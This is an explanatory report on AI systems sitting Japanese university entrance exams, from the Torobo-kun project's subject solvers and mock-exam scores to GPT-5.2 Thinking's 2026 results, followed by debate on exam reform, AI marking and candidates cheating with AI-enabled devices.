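The researchers built a separate program, or solver, for each subject. Universities and companies picked subjects that matched their own research. In 2016, six organisations worked on English, while Shizuoka University worked on Japanese history and the company Nihon Unisys on multiple-choice world history. According to NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), NII called all the programs together "Torobo-kun" and counted the best result in each subject as Torobo-kun's score. Choosing the best result after marking favours lucky results, so the totals probably overstate the programs' ability slightly.

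The programs read typed mock papers rather than the exam booklet. *The impact of A.I. on education* (Arai and Matsuzaki, 2014) describes how people typed out these papers and labelled them to show the structure of the text.

### One question through the mathematics solver

The mathematics solver translated a question into formal logic and then solved it with computer algebra. Here is an invented example of a question: "A circle has the equation x² + y² = 8. The line y = x + k meets it. Find the range of k."

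1. The program analyses each sentence with a grammar. Every word has a category, which determines how it can combine with its neighbours, and a formal meaning. "Meets" means that two figures have at least one point in common.
2. It combines the sentences, which includes working out that "it" is the circle.
3. It writes the result in the language of set theory. The circle and the line are sets of points, and some point belongs to both.
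4. It rewrites this as a statement about ordinary numbers: there are numbers x and y for which y = x + k and x² + y² = 8.
5. It removes the words "there are numbers x and y". Putting x + k in place of y gives 2x² + 2kx + k² − 8 = 0, and this equation has a solution exactly when k² is at most 16.
6. It gives the answer, which is that k lies between −4 and 4 inclusive.

Step 5 is an example of quantifier elimination. A quantifier is a phrase such as "there is" or "for every", and eliminating it leaves a condition on k alone. A high school student can do this here with the quadratic formula, but a program needs a method that works for any such statement. One such method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides the possible values into regions where none of the expressions changes sign. The expression 16 − k² is zero at −4 and 4, which gives five regions: the two points, the interval between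 them and the intervals on either side. Testing one value from each region, such as −5, −4, 0, 4 and 5, shows that the condition holds in the middle three.

The number of regions can grow extremely fast as variables are added, so a translation that introduces a few unnecessary ones can make an easy question too hard for the solver. Arai and Matsuzaki found that translating word by word often produced formulas too long for the algorithm, and the team had to develop new methods to shorten the work. By 2014 the solver could answer about half of the exam problems that could be expressed in this form. *Experience with Heuristics, Benchmarks & Standards for Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2016) reports that quantifier elimination could solve a majority of the university's mathematics questions.

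The best result came in 2016, on a mock of the University of Tokyo's written paper for science applicants. The solver earned full marks on four of the six questions and left two blank, one on probability and recurrence relations and the other on limits and integrals. It scored 80 out of 120, while students averaged 30.8. The four questions it solved included one on a volume and one on the complex plane, on which students averaged 2.4 and 3.3 marks out of 20 respectively. The solver worked without human help from the typed question to the written answer. A group led by Nagoya University built the language half of the system and a group led by Fujitsu's laboratory built the algebra half, according to NII (2016).

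### History by search and matching

History had no formal system like set theory into which a program could translate the questions. Arai and Matsuzaki found that more than three quarters of the Center Test's social studies questions asked whether statements were true, and fewer than a tenth of the exam's questions were the fill-in-the-blank or quiz kind that search technology handled well.

To judge a statement, a solver first searched textbooks for a related sentence and then decided whether the statement followed from it. Arai and Matsuzaki illustrate the second step with the novelist Yasunari Kawabata. A textbook sentence might be that Kawabata won the Nobel Prize in Literature for his novel *Snow Country*, and the exam statement might be that he wrote *Snow Country*. A human reader sees immediately that the statement is true. But a program that counts shared words would rate a sentence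 in which Kawabata criticised *Snow Country* just as highly, even though that sentence doesn't show who wrote the novel.

In an international comparison based on past history questions, the best system answered 57 percent correctly, against 25 percent for guessing. False statements were especially difficult because textbooks rarely mention what did not happen. One method was to turn a statement into quiz questions. For the statement that Kawabata won the Nobel Prize in Physics, the question would be which Nobel Prize he won. The program finds "Literature", not "Physics", and rejects the statement. The researchers Kanayama and Miyao reached 65 percent with this method, using the question-answering engine of Watson, the IBM system that had beaten a champion of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

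Essays were much harder. On the 2016 mock of the University of Tokyo's world history paper, Torobo-kun got 9 of 20 marks for one-word answers but only 3 of 20 for an essay of up to 540 characters. Students also did poorly, averaging 6.4 on the one-word answers and 4.6 on the essay. Torobo-kun's total of 16 out of 60 was slightly above theirs. The 25 percent that GPT-5.2 Thinking earned on essay questions in 2026 looks less weak given that the average student hoping to enter the university earned 24 percent on that world history mock. However, the 2026 exam had different questions and markers, and successful applicants had presumably improved a good deal by the day of the real exam.

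### Scores from 2013 to 2016

The researchers used mock exams because the Center Test's organiser published only average scores. Preparation companies could also supply the spread of students' scores, which is needed to calculate a T-score. T-scores are common in Japanese schools. The average is 50 and each standard deviation is 10 points, so a T-score of 60 is one standard deviation above average.

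| Paper | Marks available | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | Students' average in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 200 | 62 of 150 | 90 | 96 | 96.8 |
| English, written | 200 | 52 | 80 | 95 | 92.9 |
| English listening | 50 | not included | 16 | 14 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics I and A | 100 | 57 | 75 | 70 | 54.4 |
| Mathematics II and B | 100 | 41 | 77 | 59 | 46.5 |
| Physics | 100 | 39 | 42 | 62 | 45.8 |
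| Japanese history | 100 | 56 | 55 | 52 | 47.3 |
| World history | 100 | 58 | 76 | 77 | 44.8 |
| Total | 950 | 387 of 900 | 511 | 525 | 437.8 |
| T-score of the total | | 45.0 | 57.8 | 57.1 | 50 |

In 2014, the English score rose from 52 to 95, but the Mathematics I and A score fell from 57 to 40, according to NII's leaflet on that year's mock exam.

NII's 2016 release gives two national averages for the total, 454.8 in the text and 437.8 in the table. The first is the sum of the averages for the eight papers. The second fits the T-score better and is probably the average among the 120,582 students who took all eight. Torobo-kun scored well above both. Its score gave it at least an 80 percent chance of admission to some course at 535 universities (512 of them private) out of 756.

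The score of 525 depended on a fair amount of human help. In mathematics, people supplied missing dictionary entries and corrected some ambiguous readings. Without those corrections, each of the two papers would have scored 43 and the total would have been 482. In physics, people translated the whole paper into formal notation. Subtracting the 62 physics marks as well leaves 420, which is below the students' average. The project had shown that computers could do much of the reasoning in an exam, but it still needed people to interpret some of the questions.

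### Why the project gave up on the University of Tokyo

In February 2016, the Government of Japan (2016) still gave 2021 as the target date for the program to pass. That November, the researchers suspended the mock exams. They turned to industrial uses of the technology and to helping children learn, according to Glocal Khabar.

Progress had nearly stopped by then. The total rose by only 14 marks between 2015 and 2016, and the T-score slipped. Arai and Matsuzaki had estimated that an applicant needed about 80 percent on the Center Test to reach the university's own exam, or 760 marks on this mock. Even perfect scores on all five mathematics, physics and history papers would have brought the total only to 705. The rest had to come from Japanese and English, where the programs were at best about as good as the average student.

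Those were also the exam papers for which nobody had a promising method. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), a paper about Aristo, a program that answered American school science questions, attributes the end of the Todai project partly to the difficulty of building a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

The English team continued its work, and in 2019 its new system scored 185 out of 200 on the written English paper of the Center Test. Univ Journal reports that the score on the same paper had been 154 before the team applied its latest technology, and that one weakness had been questions asking which sentence doesn't belong in a passage. The timing suggests that the improvement came from training neural networks on huge quantities of ordinary text before adapting them to a particular task. Researchers had recently begun to use this approach, and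 it had greatly improved results on many reading tests.

English had looked like the most hopeless subject, but it was now one of the strongest. An extra 90 marks in English would have raised the 2016 total to 615, or 65 percent, still far below what the University of Tokyo required.

### What Arai concluded about reading

Arai said the programs failed because they did not understand what they read. In analyzing the 2013 mistakes, Arai and Matsuzaki had already found that the programs failed on problems requiring deep reading, common sense, knowledge of the world or a grasp of the situation described. They called the programs' literacy "shallow".

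In 2015 Torobo-kun had beaten the average student by about 30 marks in world history and in both mathematics papers. If it had done so without understanding anything, why had so many students, who supposedly could understand, done worse? Slides presented to a Cabinet Office panel in October 2016 included this question in almost the same words, followed by the question of whether pupils could read their own textbooks.

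Researchers took passages from textbooks in every subject except Japanese and English, including one on the German-Soviet pact of 1939, and wrote questions about them. They tested the questions on roughly 1,200 junior high and high school pupils. According to the slides, this sample was too small for firm conclusions, and a larger survey of about 15,000 was planned. Arai's Reading Skill Test, developed with the education ministry to compare human and machine reading, was eventually given to more than 40,000 students, according to Wikiwand's *Noriko H. Arai*.

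Arai's worry about pupils who can't understand their textbooks doesn't depend on how well machines do on exams. Her view of what machines can do has held up less well. GPT-5.2 Thinking earned 90 percent in Japanese and 96.5 percent in English, the two subjects in which Torobo-kun lost the most marks. In 2014, Arai and Matsuzaki saw "only little hope" that machine learning would help computers with tasks such as proving a mathematical formula, which language models now do routinely.

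It is harder to say whether Arai was wrong about understanding. One could argue that a system must grasp unfamiliar texts in some sense to answer so many questions about them. But she had watched programs get above-average marks by methods that she was sure involved no understanding. A higher score makes success without understanding less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

### LifePrompt's tests in 2024 and 2025

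LifePrompt gave the Common Test to OpenAI's GPT-4 in January 2024 and to its successor o1 a year later. Neither model was designed for entrance exams. Each year LifePrompt also gave the model the University of Tokyo's own exam. The Straits Times reports that GPT-4 scored below the passing minimum and that o1 was the first model to reach it.

| Year | Model | Common Test score | University of Tokyo's exam |
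|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 66% | failed |
| 2025 | o1 | 91% | passed |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97% | above the highest human total |

Press reports disagree about what the percentages in the third column measure. Mail.ru's *ChatGPT попробовал сдать вступительные экзамены в вузы. Сколько он набрал* describes all three as overall accuracy on the exam. Kyodo's report, published as Inquirer's *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*, applies them only to the subjects that applicants to Humanities I typically choose, and gives the 15-subject figure for 2026 separately. IntelliNews follows Kyodo.

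Kyodo is almost certainly right, since Mail.ru names Kyodo as its source and has no independent evidence for its version. The two averages both came to 97 percent in 2026, so anyone who took them for a single figure could easily have attached the earlier scores to the wrong one. The series of 66, 91 and 97 percent therefore covers the subjects of a would-be law student at the University of Tokyo. The 96.9 percent average for 15 subjects is not part of that series, so subtracting 91 from it does not give a year's progress.

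ReseMom (2025) reported a 2025 score above 90 percent, 24.4 points higher than the previous year's. If the scores of 66 percent for 2024 and 91 percent for 2025 are rounded to the nearest whole number, the 2024 score must have been between 66.1 and 66.5 percent, and the 2025 score between 90.5 and 90.9.

Compared with real applicants to the University of Tokyo, ChatGPT went from a candidate with poor prospects in 2024 to a strong one in 2025. The university reports that applicants to Humanities I averaged 724 out of 900, or 80 percent, on the 2024 Common Test. GPT-4 would have been about 14 points behind them. In 2025, the applicants who got through to the university's own exam averaged 861 out of 1,000. o1's score of about 907 would have been above that average but below the best applicant's 979.

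The gain from 2025 to 2026 was much smaller than the previous year's because few marks were left to win. GPT-4 lost about 34 percent of the marks, o1 about 9 percent and GPT-5.2 Thinking about 3 percent. Lost marks fell by nearly three quarters in the first year and by about two thirds in the second.

### From subject solvers to a reasoning model

The Todai researchers had to specify how their programs should interpret text. If the dictionary had no entry for "meets", or gave it the wrong meaning, the mathematics solver could not translate the question about the line and the circle, however good its algebra was. GPT-4 had no such dictionary. It learned vocabulary, facts and methods of solution together as OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing.

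General training also lets a language model use what it learned in one subject to answer questions in another, because the same network handles them all. A conversation in an English paper may depend on how a train timetable works, and a politics question may depend on reading a percentage correctly. Torobo-kun's English solver could not use anything from the programs for history or mathematics, because different teams had built them in different ways.

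The older approach had one great advantage. Once the mathematics solver had translated a question correctly, its algebra could be trusted, and it left a blank when it couldn't finish. On the 2016 written paper, it got full marks for every question it answered. A language model, by contrast, can produce a confident solution with a mistake in the middle. This helps to explain why o1 scored only 38 out of 120 on the University of Tokyo's 2025 mathematics paper for science applicants, less than half of Torobo-kun's 80 on the mock nine years earlier. The comparison is loose because the papers differed in difficulty and in how the markers treated written working. Still, general models seem to have caught up with the older specialised systems much later in advanced mathematics than in other subjects.

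Longer reasoning closed that gap. GPT-4 was an ordinary language model, whereas o1 was the first of the reasoning models that OpenAI (2025) calls its o-series. On the question about the circle, a reasoning model could find the range from −4 to 4 and then test the end points. With k = 4 the equation becomes 2x² + 8x + 8 = 0, whose only solution is x = −2, so the line just touches the circle and 4 belongs in the range. With k = 5 there is no real solution. Computer algebra programs test sample values in a similar way, but a reasoning model has no built-in step that makes it do so, and it can still make mistakes.

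It is unclear how much of the 24-point gain came from reasoning, because OpenAI also improved its training data and methods in other ways between releasing GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in late 2024. A fair test would give the same papers to two models that differed only in how long they reasoned.

Image input eliminated the last task that people had done for Torobo-kun. Physics questions often rely on a diagram of a slope or a circuit, and in 2016 a person had to describe the situation in formal notation before the solver could begin. That person did part of the candidate's work, since deciding which forces and quantities matter is often the hard part of a physics problem. By the spring of 2026, LifePrompt could convert the University of Tokyo's questions into images and give them to GPT-5.2 Thinking without interpreting them first. The model then had to read everything itself, which made new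 errors possible, such as misjudging the colours on a map.

### How well the years compare

Torobo-kun's 55 percent in 2016 and GPT-4's 66 percent in 2024 are not directly comparable, so the difference does not measure eight years of progress. Torobo-kun took eight papers of a commercial mock exam, with human help on three, and LifePrompt's Humanities I average for GPT-4 covers a different set of papers.

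Torobo-kun's scores are hard to compare from year to year. The project used mock exams from the preparation school Yoyogi Seminar in 2013 and 2014, and from Benesse in 2015 and 2016. A T-score depends on who else sits the exam, so part of the rise from 45.0 to 57.8 may reflect a different group of students. Comparing 2015 with 2016 is safer because the company and the type of exam stayed the same.

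The change from the Center Test to the Common Test in 2021 affected English most. The old exam gave 200 marks for the written paper and 50 for listening, while the new one gives 100 for each. Torobo-kun earned 44 percent of the English marks in 2016 but would have earned only 38 percent under the new weights, because it did so poorly in listening. The Common Test also dropped the separate questions on pronunciation and grammar and added more reading. We therefore can't infer from the 185 marks scored in 2019 how that system would have done on the reading paper that GPT-5.2 Thinking took.

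In 2025 the exam changed again to match a new school curriculum. The main addition was Information I, which raised the total for applicants to the University of Tokyo from 900 marks to 1,000. Obunsha's *2025 年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2025) notes that averages tend to be high in years of major change, and candidates averaged nearly 70 percent in Information I.

This may have helped o1 a little. If o1 got full marks in Information I, the most the new paper could have contributed, it would have earned about 807 of the other 900 marks, or just under 90 percent. The extra subject can therefore explain at most about one percentage point of the gain over GPT-4. The other papers may also have been somewhat easier than in 2024, but hardly by enough to account for the remaining 23 points.

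ChatGPT's score on the Humanities I subjects rose by 6 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. Easier exams are unlikely to explain the rise, because candidates' average scores fell over the same period, by more than 10 points in Information I.

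## The debate over entrance exams and teaching

Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, said it was only natural for AI to score highly on entrance exams, just as calculators are faster and more accurate than people. Kyodo published his remarks on 27 April 2026 in its report on GPT-5.2 Thinking's top scores on the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University entrance exams. Kurihara argued that people shouldn't compete with AI in the same areas, because AI excels at absorbing existing data while people are better at creating new value. He said it was time to rethink entrance exams that focus on memorized knowledge and calculation.

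In the same report, LifePrompt's Satoshi Endo said AI is progressing so fast that companies should plan their use of it 10 to 20 years ahead. He had been more cautious in January, when, according to Mail.ru, he said the model's Common Test score in Japanese showed that it still couldn't fully organise information written in that language.

### Calls to teach and test other skills

Also on 27 April, business leaders and economists on the government's Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy made a similar case about schools. According to The Straits Times' *Japan govt panel members urge review in education to better adapt*, they want less emphasis on memorisation and correct calculation, and more on the ability to acquire new skills. They complained that schools train pupils to answer given questions, which AI does well. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi replied that she hoped to improve what schools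 teach and update it periodically. The council's proposals may have practical effects because its discussions inform the government's budgets.

The members cited a May 2022 economy ministry projection that the two abilities most in demand would change from caution and responsibility in 2015 to problem-solving and accurate prediction in 2050. The projection is a weak guide to which skills will stay scarce, because it dates from six months before ChatGPT appeared and GPT-5.2 Thinking did so well at problem-solving in January.

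Katsuya Uenoyama, who runs the AI company PKSHA Technology, argued in a paper for an education ministry meeting on 15 July that having knowledge is less valuable now that AI can find, explain and apply it so easily. He thinks deciding what to achieve and which questions to ask matters more. He would redesign education around increasing pupils' motivation, because AI speeds up learning only for people who want to learn. Much of his evidence comes from watching entrepreneurs, who he says can learn most skills when they need them. But entrepreneurs are unusually motivated, and many had already learned to read difficult texts and handle figures at school.

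### An exam that had already changed

The complaint about memory and calculation doesn't fit the Common Test very well. Many Japanese want the old National Center Test back because they find the Common Test harder. In Toyo Keizai on 29 July 2026, the writer Issei Nishioka argued that they were overlooking the reasons for the change, which include progress in AI and the demands of society. The 2026 papers asked candidates to trace programs, combine sources and explain unfamiliar experiments. GPT-5.2 Thinking still did very well on them, so requiring more thinking doesn't make an exam too hard for AI.

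Sayo Kimura, of Fukui Prefectural University, defends machine-marked questions but is less sure about the new Common Test. In a research note from January 2024, she writes that question writers had decades of experience in making good multiple-choice papers and had worked independently of the ministry's administrators. She accepts that the old Center Test had faults, but she worries that universities will trust the Common Test as they trusted the Center Test, without examining its new kinds of question for themselves. Kimura wrote two years before the January 2026 result, so she was not responding to Kurihara, but her note is a reminder that a new question type can be worse than the one it replaces.

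### Whether a machine's score counts against the exam

GPT-5.2 Thinking's score did not change any candidate's ranking. The last unit of the triangle question still separated the few candidates who solved it from the rest, even though three AI models also solved it. Showing that the exam fails to measure learning would require evidence about people that LifePrompt's test does not provide, such as evidence that students with high scores do no better at university than similar students with low scores.

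An exam can, however, accurately measure a skill that has lost its value. An entrance exam in abacus arithmetic, for example, would be almost impossible to bluff and would rank candidates fairly, and pupils would practise for years to pass it. Once everyone owned a calculator, much of that practice would be a waste of time.

This is the best argument for changing the Common Test, because pupils study what the exam rewards. Lee Kyu-min, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, said at a forum in November 2026, "It is hard to change education without changing how we assess students." He was talking about South Korea, whose national exam faces the same criticism (*AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan*, The Korea Times, 2026).

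Kurihara's comparison with calculators also supports the other side. Calculators have been cheap for decades, yet candidates still do the Common Test's sums by hand, presumably because schools think the practice teaches them something. But AI takes over far more of the work than a calculator does. In the triangle question, GPT-5.2 Thinking selected the sine rule and did the multiplication, while a calculator would have helped candidates only with the multiplication.

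Shogi (Japanese chess) players can struggle when they rely on AI for the reasoning as well as the answer, according to Yoshiharu Habu, one of the game's most successful players. Nearly all professionals now use AI in some way, but Habu wrote in April 2026 that even experienced players become more likely to blunder when an opponent makes a move their AI preparation didn't cover. He compares this to being set down by helicopter at 1,000 metres and told to climb from there. Players who have worked out for themselves why a move is good can keep thinking after an unexpected move. Habu also believes AI can cut five years of learning to six months for people who bring their own questions to it.

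People still need to know some chemistry to notice when a model's answer is wrong, even if the model is usually more accurate than they are. Many candidates left the water out of the equilibrium constant in January's chemistry exam, and they would probably have accepted the answer of a model that made the same mistake.

But they seldom need to produce it as quickly as the Common Test requires. People gain least from competing with software at processing routine material quickly. The January result is therefore a better argument against the exam's time pressure than against its subject matter.

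### The education ministry on AI in schools

In 2026 the education ministry considered how pupils should use AI and what they should still learn without it. On 13 February, 宇都宮 (2026) proposed to the ministry's curriculum working group on information and technology, on behalf of OpenAI Japan, that pupils use AI in every subject, with Information I and its advanced sequel at the centre. Pupils would learn to use AI, handle it responsibly and understand its characteristics. The slides, *初中等教育におけるAI活用と社会におけるAIの進化*, also promoted ChatGPT's study mode, which takes a learner through a problem in steps. OpenAI would gain customers from such a curriculum, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

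デロイト トーマツ's *生成AIの活用を通じた教育課題の解決・教育DXの加速* (2026) describes five trials of AI tools for schools, which the ministry also paid for and which ran from July 2025 to February 2026. In one trial, a tool chose news stories related to the lesson, and more than nine in ten of the pupils who had understood the lesson found it more interesting than usual. The figure excludes pupils who hadn't understood, and novelty may explain some of the interest. In another trial, AI drafted teaching plans for children with special needs. The 303 teachers saved an average of 26 minutes per plan, or about 12 percent, and those with five years' experience or less saved 59 minutes.

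Tools that make people think were less successful in the trials. One that deliberately withheld answers helped pupils to think longer and more deeply, but some found it stressful and switched to a search tool. Teachers reacted similarly to a planning assistant designed to stop them from "outsourcing" their thinking. They learned something from its questions but found it tiring and didn't take it up. Habu's advice to master the reasoning is hard to follow when a quicker tool is readily available.

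### Written answers in the Common Test

Under MEXT's rules for 2026, the Common Test is supposed to assess how well students express themselves, although it includes no written answers. The ministry had planned for the test to include, from the start, written answers in Japanese and mathematics, and to use commercial English tests. It dropped both plans in November and December 2019.

The ministry then set up a panel of experts to find out what had gone wrong. 大学入試のあり方に関する検討会議's *これまでの主な意見の概要（第１回～第19回）* (2020) records harsh criticism of the reforms. Some speakers thought the reformers had become so idealistic that they ignored what was feasible, had misjudged what the Center Test already did, and had never clearly defined terms such as "thinking and judgement". One member couldn't see how written answers and English tests had become the main policies, since the debate had begun with universities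 that admitted students without testing them. MEXT published the panel's final report in July 2021, with a chapter on written answers, but the Common Test still doesn't include them.

About 438,000 people sat the 2026 Japanese paper. If two markers each spent one minute on every candidate's answer to a single written question, they would need about 14,600 hours. Five hundred markers could do that in under 30 hours each, so the volume is manageable, but they would all have to apply the same standard. Candidates would also have trouble marking themselves before they apply, because they would have to guess how much credit a marker would give for a partial explanation.

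AI could now help with the marking. South Korean schools are testing Chaeum AI, which proposes a score for a written answer and gives reasons for it. A teacher then accepts or changes the score. The Korea Times reports that 66 schools used it in 2025 and more than 130 in 2026. According to Lee, who helped develop it, its scores match those of human markers about as often as trained markers agree with each other. Teachers in the trial still needed long discussions to settle what counts as a valid explanation.

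In The Korea Times' *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (2026), Song Ki-chang, the chancellor of Sungsan Hyo University, objects that AI would reward the most conventional answers and that students would learn to write for the machine. Lee's agreement figures don't rule this out. If 95 of 100 students write conventional answers, an AI that marks those correctly and the five original ones badly will still agree with human markers nearly all the time. A fair test would measure agreement on the unusual answers separately.

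Japan is moving more slowly. The education ministry (MEXT) has commissioned a study of whether universities can safely use generative AI to write and mark their own entrance exams. The ministry hopes this will reduce mistakes and give academics more time for research. Saga University leads the work with Tohoku and Kansai universities, on a 2025 budget of about 10 million yen. The project is meant to produce guidelines for all universities, but it does not commit the ministry to written answers in the Common Test.

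### Interviews, essays and school records

More than half of Japan's university entrants now get in by routes that finish before the new year. Universities choose these students using combinations of school records, essays, interviews and tests. The education ministry, MEXT, favours this broad assessment. In an August 2025 review of the exam centre, it said that universities should judge applicants' knowledge, their thinking and expression, and their willingness to learn independently and with others. A machine-marked exam can hardly measure this willingness to learn.

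Submitted writing has become much weaker evidence, however. An applicant can ask a model how to write a statement of purpose, give it the university's admission policy, and have it grade and revise the draft. One teacher told the magazine *Career Guidance* in April 2026 that setting and marking written work seemed to be losing its point. GPT-5.2 Thinking did poorly on the University of Tokyo's history essays, but that offers little reassurance about statements of purpose, which need no historical sources and which applicants can revise for weeks.

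In March 2026 the ministry told universities to interview every applicant in the early rounds, starting with that autumn's. The Korean broadcaster SBS, citing Nikkei, reports that the ministry did so because generative AI had made it hard to tell applicants apart by their essays and personal statements, and because some universities had been basing most of an applicant's score on a written test, which the ministry had allowed only as one part of the assessment. Universities may interview online but can't replace the conversation with written questions or use AI to assess applicants.

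Some universities responded by cutting back the early rounds. Toyo University is dropping its test-based route for 2027, Seikei University cancelled one it had planned, and Tokai University is reducing subjects and exam sites. An official at a private university near Osaka said it couldn't interview anywhere near its current number of applicants. If other universities do the same, more applicants will have to use the main round from January to March, where written exams matter most. The rule, which the ministry introduced partly because of AI, could then increase the importance of the kind of exam that AI passes.

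### Exams on computers

*実施会場の拡大や常時受験も､紙と鉛筆からパソコンに代替するだけではない｢CBT｣で変わる大学入試* (田嶋, 2026) reports that universities are starting to use computer-based tests in earnest. Computers make it easier to open more test sites, and perhaps to let candidates choose their test date.

AI would make some of this easier. An exam that runs all year needs many more questions than one held on a single weekend, and a model can draft them for experts to check. If candidates typed their answers, an AI marker would also not need to read handwriting. But candidates who sit the exam early could photograph questions and pass them on, so the organisers would need a large stock of questions of equal difficulty.

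Computers would also let an exam include AI. Candidates could be asked to find the mistake in a model's solution, or to work with the same approved model on a task too long for one person. This would directly test the skill of checking. But such an exam would be new and need years of trials, and the history of the written answers shows the risk of announcing an exam before testing it.

### Cheating with devices

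The January result is most directly relevant to cheating, because a candidate who secretly consults ChatGPT now gets much better answers than in 2024. Even a good exam cannot measure what a candidate has learned if the candidate copied the answers.

Candidates who cheated used to need other people's help. During the January 2022 Common Test, a candidate sent questions out of the exam hall and got answers from university students who didn't know they were helping someone cheat. MEXT still asks universities to display warnings about the case and about the criminal penalties that candidates and anyone who knowingly helps them can face. According to The Straits Times' *AI smart glasses banned in exam halls in South Korea*, an 18-year-old in 2024 photographed questions in Waseda University's entrance exam with camera glasses, posted them on X and paid online tutors to answer. With AI, a candidate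 no longer needs a helper, who might be slow, give wrong answers or report the cheating.

The exam centre tightened its rules after the 2022 leak. From January 2023, candidates had to put their phones on the desk before the exam and show that they were off. Supervisors could ask them to take off glasses or masks for a check, and wearing earphones counted as cheating unless the centre had approved them, as it does for hearing aids. 時事通信's *共通テスト、出願開始 来月6日まで* (2022) adds that the centre warned candidates it might go to the police. MEXT later commissioned the centre to study precautions used abroad and ways to detect or block radio signals, and received its report in March 2024.

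These measures didn't stop a candidate from cheating with electronic devices in the January 2026 Common Test, the same exam that GPT-5.2 Thinking took. On 19 January, the day after it ended, MEXT asked universities to arrange seats so that supervisors could walk around easily, and to tell supervisors to watch candidates' hands and eyes. In the same notice, MEXT mentioned that someone else had probably taken a graduate school applicant's place in an online interview, so interviews need identity checks too. On 3 June, after a working group studied the problem, MEXT sent universities a longer list of precautions.

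Smart glasses are particularly difficult to police. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried a commercial pair that sent the questions from an undergraduate engineering exam to a language model and displayed its answers on the lenses. According to NDTV's *AI Smart Glasses Are Becoming Students' New Cheat Code*, the result would have ranked among the top five in a class of more than 100, where the average was 72. Meng Zili, one of the researchers, later wondered how much students still need to memorise and whether exams should allow AI.

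Checks at the door aren't enough to prevent cheating. At Yonsei University on 10 October 2026, supervisors inspected applicants' glasses before a written mathematics exam, but one applicant apparently swapped an ordinary pair for smart glasses after getting the paper. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Student caught using AI smart glasses in Yonsei entrance exam* reports that a supervisor noticed. The case also shows that requiring written answers doesn't prevent cheating, since the glasses can display a full solution for the wearer to copy. Blocking radio signals would stop glasses that depend on a phone or a distant server, but not glasses with a model small enough to run on the device.

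Thomas Corbin, who studies such devices at Deakin University in Australia, sees no way to keep exams reliable. He told Liu (2026), in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*, that for every few reported cases, many more go unreported. Unreported cases are hard to count, and his conclusion seems too sweeping for an exam whose organisers can supply the computers and inspect what candidates wear. But officials have begun to share his worry. Seoul's education superintendent, Jung Geun-sik, had already proposed abolishing South Korea's national exam by 2040. In November 2026, after that month's cheating cases, he said he wondered whether it would still be viable in a year or two.
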